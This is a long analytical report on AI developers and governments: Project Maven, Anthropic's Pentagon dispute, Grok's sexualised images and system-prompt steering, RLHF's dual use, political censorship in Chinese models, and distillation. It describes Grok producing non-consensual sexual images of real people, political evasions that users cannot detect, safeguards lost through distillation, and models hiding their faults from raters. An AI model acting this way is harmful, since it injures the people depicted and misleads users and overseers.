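The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. In March 2018, Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

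Google published its AI principles six days later. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

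Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, complained that Google had thought about the lives its software might take and ignored those it might save. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, argued in the Washington Post in 2019 that elected officials should decide such matters and that technology executives have no mandate to do so.

That December, Business Insider reported that Karp's company, Palantir, had taken over the work Google gave up, and the defence start-up Anduril had already won a Maven contract. The project then grew well beyond labelling video. By February 2024, according to Bloomberg, it had helped find targets for American air strikes in the Middle East. That May, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

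So the work went ahead, and there is no sign that Palantir asked for the limits Google's staff wanted. The protest may have influenced the Pentagon, though. An advisory board began drafting ethical principles for military AI in 2018, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. They apply whoever the supplier is and require that people stay responsible for AI systems and can switch them off. But the Pentagon had already issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, so it might have written the principles without the protest.

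Google removed its pledge on weapons on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead and work with companies that share their values. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer list forbidden uses. Competition therefore helped end the refusal, though Google's executives seem to have had authoritarian states in mind as rivals, rather than Palantir.

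That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Claude helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and it ran on Palantir's Maven system.

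The dispute became public because of reports that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the reporting, Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some operations. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes a Pentagon memo that ordered officials to write similar language into AI contracts within 180 days. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

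Anthropic would not allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and he thought this was legal only because the law had not kept up. He wrote that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

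In Stevenson's terms, the objection to surveillance is mainly a disagreement in attitude, while the objection to weapons is mainly a disagreement in belief. A sufficiently reliable model would remove much of the objection to weapons but make the objection to surveillance more pressing.

### Who should decide?

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore mostly arguing over who should have the power to rule out these uses.

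The government argues that that power belongs to people who answer to voters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders cannot plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This concern had some basis, as judges later noted that the restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

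Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, declining to sell a product for two purposes is different from commanding troops.

A group of organisations did not want to rely on either side. In a letter to Congress, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), they argued that Americans should not need a private company to be the last defender of their constitutional rights, because "That is Congress's job." This points to a weakness in the government's argument. "Lawful use" carries the authority of elected lawmakers only where they have considered that use, and in April the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models.

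### The government's response

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere, but the government had other options. Amodei said that before the talks failed, it had threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its limits. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

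On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. According to *Case*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court proceedings, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

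### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract expresses them differently:

| Subject | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General scope | Everything except two uses | All lawful purposes, subject to the limits below |
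| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained" monitoring of private information; from March 2, no deliberate tracking, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | The AI may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |

The clause on weapons applies only where policy requires human control, so it allows more than it might seem to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service explains that a weapon can meet this standard without a person approving each target. OpenAI relies more on technical barriers. It supplies its models only over the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also controls its own safety software and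 has staff with security clearances involved in the work.

Critics doubted that these limits would hold. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance misleading at best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* highlighted OpenAI's statement that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That is a weak threat against a customer that had just punished another supplier for saying no. Still, OpenAI could detect some violations itself, and it says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the government later loosens them.

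The surveillance clause is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed what its successor agreed to. Amodei had complained about purchased records on February 26, but the contract language OpenAI published two days later did not mention them. Users protested, and The Decoder reported that they made Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that covered purchased data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon had shared the company's aims on surveillance throughout. Even so, the order of events suggests that the wording would have been weaker if Anthropic had quietly signed or left.

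The new clause covers only intentional surveillance and binds the Pentagon only when it uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI also opposed the supply-chain designation.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official admitted in February that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly, because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. By September 10, the transition away from Claude was about 90 percent complete, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude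 and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, having missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that cites the BBC, also reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Google, which gave up Maven in 2018, thus gained from another developer's refusal.

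Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both Sankar and Michael had reason to play down any loss. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than the replacement models.

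Replacing Anthropic took about seven months, but most of the work that moved was work Anthropic had been glad to do. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders are unlikely to find out whether a classified system monitors Americans, so the public record can't show whether either of the uses Anthropic refused has gone ahead.

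The Pentagon also now wants to use several models, which will make future refusals less effective. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever supplied it. With several in use, if one developer withdraws, the other models are already installed.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with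 Anthropic or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the case under the other law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The majority held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

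Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until the court rules, the military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work.

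Other developers can draw mixed lessons from the case. Anthropic lost its largest military customer, and *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small defence start-ups were soon taking calls from generals. But the company gained users, and investors still bought its shares in November. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges. A smaller company with one big government contract might not survive the same treatment.

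The dispute also brought the question before lawmakers. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they choose targets. The rules would also forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft protects Americans from surveillance less specifically than rival Democratic bills, and that it urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. If Congress passes the draft, the limits will apply to every supplier, including those that never asked for any, and will come from elected representatives, as the government's supporters say they should.

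### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of X's owner, xAI, would alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The 3 million may include some pictures of imaginary or consenting adults. The New York Times estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

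OpenAI and Google prohibited such images, although Wired had reported in December that people were sharing ways around their filters. Reuters later gave Grok photographs of its own reporters and told it they had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

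Elon Musk said users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. He also said Grok was meant to allow some nudity, but only of imaginary adults. xAI's own rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people, so the company differed from its rivals both in what it wanted to permit and in how well it enforced its rules.

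On January 9, xAI limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Fewer such images then appeared in public, but Reuters' second round of tests, run after both changes, indicated that people could still make them in private.

Governments reacted faster than they had to Stable Diffusion. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general on January 14, and the European Commission on January 26. Britain had already passed a law against creating intimate images without consent, and it brought the law into force on February 6.

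The other providers' refusals did not protect the women in these pictures. But this was only partly displacement, because probably few of Grok's users had tried another chatbot first. Specialised "nudify" apps had existed for years, but people had to look for them and often pay. Grok was free, worked within seconds and appeared directly beneath the photographs, so it created much of the demand it met. The refusals made xAI's position harder to defend, since they showed that a company could offer a popular image generator and still block most of these requests. However, the changes in law and enforcement were a response to what xAI allowed rather than to its rivals' refusals.

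### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He distinguished it from the similar excuse that a person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second excuse, he imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if nobody could detect that share in any one bowl.

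This reply works less well when a replacement is waiting. If one bandit stays at home and another man takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans. Anyone who judges actions by their results then has to ask what the refusal really changes, including its effects on how other people behave. The comparison can be put as a formula, which is not Glover's own. Let *H* be the harm if a developer accepts the work, *q* the chance that another takes it after a refusal, and *H*′ the harm in that case. The refusal then prevents

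*H* − *qH*′.

The excuse is sound only if *qH*′ is at least as large as *H*. A replacement that is certain has to do at least as much harm as the developer would have done, and one that is less than certain has to do more. If a replacement is 90 percent likely and its stricter terms reduce the harm by a quarter, refusing reduces the expected harm by about a third (1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325). If the replacement is equally likely but more careless, and does 20 percent more harm, refusing raises the expected harm by 8 percent (1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08).

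Project Maven comes closest to supporting the excuse that a competitor will do the work anyway. Another company took over the work, apparently without stricter terms, and greatly expanded it. Anthropic was also nearly certain to be replaced, but its refusal probably helped to tighten the surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract, and it gave Congress a reason to act. However, the penalties Anthropic faced may discourage the next developer from refusing.

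Grok's images multiplied because they were so easy to make. When xAI restricted the tool, the surge of public images subsided even though other tools remained available. xAI would therefore have had a poor excuse if it had said that another company would have supplied the images anyway, because that assumes the amount of harm is the same whoever supplies the tool.

The value of *q* also depends on what other developers decide. Suppose three companies could each do the work, and each accepts because the other two would. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, but the work would not have gone ahead if all three had refused.

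Some people would refuse whatever the result. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. A developer could follow this principle absolutely, or use it only to decide cases where refusing would not change the outcome. A company that followed it absolutely would refuse even if a more careless rival were certain to step in. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree resembles this absolute version, although he also argued from consequences and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

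The formula also assumes that the developer is right about the harm. If Robert Work was right that Maven would save lives, *H* was negative, Google's refusal was a mistake, and Palantir limited the damage by replacing Google. People who think elected governments should decide on lawful military uses can welcome displacement because it prevents one company's judgment from becoming national policy.

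## Can safety research be turned to purposes its authors did not intend?

Once a developer publishes a research method, it cannot control who uses it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI developed it to teach machines what people want, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

### How human feedback trains a model

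Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores the machine's behaviour. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a machine that learns from a crude formula may score well without doing what its makers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this problem to wider concerns that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. The six authors, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, worked at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind.

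Their method replaces the formula with people's judgments:

1. People compare outputs. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better behaviour.
2. A separate program, called the reward model, learns to predict which output people will prefer.
3. The original model practises producing outputs that the reward model scores highly.

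If two outputs have scores of *A* and *B*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^*A*/(e^*A* + e^*B*).

The reward model predicts that people will prefer an output that scores one point higher than another in 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher in 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score outputs without human help, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the machine did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

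*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to train the reward model. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

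The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. They also wanted a low "alignment tax" (the loss of ability that can come with making a model behave better), because developers might not adopt a technique that made their products worse. Their safety technique made the product much better, so companies with no interest in safety also had a reason to use it.

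### Did human feedback speed up the race?

OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Google and Chinese investors, who had held back from giant language models, changed course. Some people who feared powerful AI concluded that safety researchers had supplied the technique that made chatbots sell.

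Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI by then. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the research as a foundation for harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work too complex to check unaided. Researchers could not test those methods until the basic one worked. He thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it was worth money. He also argued that avoiding human feedback would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress more sudden when people found out. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

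Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and he credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own human feedback system. He thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano put the effect of its release at one to four weeks. Habryka worried even more that it had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race.

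Christiano and Habryka disagree mostly about what would have happened without the research. If Christiano is right, somebody would have made an equally attractive chatbot at about the same time, either through imitation learning or by developing human feedback for commercial reasons. If Habryka is right, the alternatives would have been so much worse, for so long, that much of the investment would have come later.

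InstructGPT gives some evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. People preferred it about 73 percent of the time to a version trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. That preference is clear, but it doesn't show how much better the answers were or whether customers would have paid for the weaker version.

Christiano and his critics also discussed two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second used reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But the first also depended on human feedback, because it had learned by imitating the answers human reviewers rated highest. Comparing the two can therefore show only whether reinforcement learning adds much beyond that imitation, and even this result is uncertain because OpenAI may have trained them on different data.

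Habryka later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of a product that failed without the method. He relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and one participant replied that Microsoft had simply done the training badly. The evidence suggests that human ratings made chatbots much easier to sell, but that a simpler way of using the ratings might have been enough.

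Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers' work achieved nothing either way. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If the research made human feedback available two years early, it may have brought forward both the products and the harder safety research that builds on it. Christiano's defence is strongest if companies could have built the products without human feedback but safety researchers could not have developed the harder methods without it. The critics are right only if the products came sooner and the world would have used the extra time well had they come later.

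Christiano accepts that safety-minded people may have done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place, and he thinks this is the stronger criticism.

### Whose preferences?

A model trained to satisfy its raters will do so whoever they are. Suppose a user asks about a banned protest, and the model produces one frank answer and one that repeats the government's position. A company can tell its raters to prefer either answer. The reward model then learns that preference, and the rest of the training is the same in both cases.

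Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose values their models were aligned to in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had picked from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The paper does not present any of these groups as the right source of values. It suggests that developers might one day build models that different groups can adapt to their own values.

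"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" warns that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. When the researchers told InstructGPT, the model they trained, to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### Political restrictions in Chinese models

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national unity or social stability. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before they open to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

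Two studies from 2026 measured how models from China handle politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins may also explain the difference.

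One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and set each activity in China, in a foreign democracy and in an imaginary place. Within each set of three, only the names of the cities and the government changed. The refusal rates in English were:

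| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an imaginary place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help with mobilising people more often (60 percent) than requests that only expressed a view (33 percent). Even when the cause supported the government, they refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors suppress collective action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could label such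 criticism correctly about 95 percent of the time, so they could tell it apart from organising but often refused both.

In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. Such evasions made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss many of them.

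Neither study proves that Chinese regulation caused these patterns or shows how the restrictions were built in. The developers could have used human feedback, chosen the training data selectively, or blocked requests before they reached the model. Liu and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models was wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful ones. Their stronger result comes from changing the place names, because this compares each model with itself.

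The pattern extends beyond China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when asked in Russian about political figures. In some cases, the model may have refused only because it did not recognise the person.

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. They attribute this to state-coordinated media in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the affected models. These models could have picked up the slant from their training data without OpenAI or Anthropic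 choosing it.

### Grok's changing instructions

xAI has altered Grok's politics through its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's question. This works because training has made models good at following instructions, and it is much quicker and cheaper than training the model again.

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, 2025, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that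 the prompts caused most of the slant.

Some changes to Grok followed complaints from Elon Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates (WBUR, 2025). In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims supported by evidence (Fortune, 2025). Grok soon praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for about a week.

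The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's. xAI then instructed the model to rely on its own analysis, to remove a political influence that the company said it had not intended.

### Disagreement or manipulation?

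A political slant can be legitimate. Every developer has to decide how its model should handle contested subjects, and someone who finds most chatbots too progressive may reasonably want a different kind. Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media" is part of an old argument about which sources to trust. Chinese developers must follow published laws, and some users may share the priorities behind them.

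The complaint of manipulation is stronger when users cannot tell what the developer has done. Users who get an open refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but they have no such warning when an answer is false or quietly leaves out the main point. Pan and Xu expect the greatest harm to people who know little about a subject, because they are the least likely to notice. But a false answer does not prove intent to deceive, since models also produce false answers on subjects with little training text.

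By this standard, xAI's record is mixed. It published prompt changes, so outsiders could see what it had told Grok to do, but most users never read prompts. Musk also advertised Grok as politically neutral while the company was moving its answers in a chosen direction. In the clearest case of concealed manipulation, in May 2025, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the passage.

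Disclosure becomes harder when one company builds on another's model. A business that adapts a Chinese model for customer service may pass on restrictions it does not know about. Liu and colleagues could not determine how many of the restrictions are in the model itself, and so would be in every copy, and how many are in the developer's own service.

### Copying a model without its safeguards

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities from a model without having its weights. The developer sends the model many requests, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

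A competitor that trains a model on another model's answers may not copy the original's safeguards. Some of those safeguards are refusals of dangerous requests that the original model learned in training, and others are separate programs that check requests and flag suspicious accounts. A competitor that collects answers about programming will collect few refusals, and the separate programs stay with the original company. The new model's safety then depends on its own developer. If that developer releases the model's weights, users can remove whatever safeguards it has.

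Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
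| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and computers, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

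Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The allegations against DeepSeek involve the fewest exchanges but are the most relevant to the misuse of safety research. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers, a job that previously depended on human judgments. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If this is correct, DeepSeek used a model from a company founded to make AI safer to help train political restrictions into its own models.

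A campaign of 150,000 exchanges could be large enough to matter. InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts for imitation and 33,000 for the reward model, so a modest amount of data can change how a model behaves. But we can't tell from this comparison how much ability DeepSeek gained.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and uses the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its post summarises the account data without reproducing it, includes no reply from the three developers, and does not name the other companies it says saw the same activity on their platforms. The details are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot verify them from the post. The claim about lost safeguards is even weaker, because Anthropic presents it as a likely consequence and gives no safety tests of the resulting models.

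Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. That question is separate from the danger to the public. A company that cheated to get Claude's answers would have wronged Anthropic, but it would not have made the public less safe if it added strong safeguards. It could do far more harm if it paid for every answer with Anthropic's permission and added no safeguards.

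Distillation also shortens the time a cautious developer can gain by holding back, just as copying by the follower shortens the leader's pause in Gan's two-country model.

### Advancing protection faster than danger

Researchers could avoid helping careless rivals by publishing nothing, but then careful developers would not benefit either. In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed in *Differential technology development* judging technologies by how they affect one another's risks, and changing the order in which they arrive. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Governments and funders would speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Support for low-emission energy already works this way, because it brings forward a safer substitute for fossil fuels.

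AI research should be judged by whether it advances protection more than danger, given who will use it. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and adequate protection in 30, leaving the public exposed for six months. Research that brings protection forward by eight months and the danger by two closes the gap. If it instead brings protection forward by two months and the danger by eight, the gap doubles to 12 months.

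Christiano and Habryka disagree about both the harm and the benefit of training AI models on human feedback. Habryka thinks it brought the danger much closer, while Christiano thinks it did so only slightly and gave safety researchers an earlier start on harder problems. Some critics doubt even that benefit, because a model that has learned to please its raters may hide its faults instead of losing them. Christiano replies that the method also makes it easier to create realistic examples of such faults for study.

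The likely users of a method matter because rivals can adopt the useful part and leave the rest. Human feedback spread widely because it improved the product, so even companies that cared little about safety had good reason to use it. Publishing the details of OpenAI's expensive monitoring of its own models would do little to help a careless rival build a more powerful model, but such a rival would also be the least likely to pay for the monitoring. Software repairs like those of Project Glasswing largely avoid this problem because they work even if a careless company takes no precautions.

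## Which arrangements keep a safety measure in force among rivals with different values?

Unlike software repairs, most safety measures last only as long as developers keep to them. Rivals can keep to the same measure without settling their differences. Drivers who disagree about speed mostly obey the same limit because it applies to all of them, the police can measure their speed, and fines offset some of the benefit of speeding. The same three questions apply to arrangements among AI developers: whether they bind companies that disagree, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether they reduce the gain from being first.

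### How company policies became law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. They add that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

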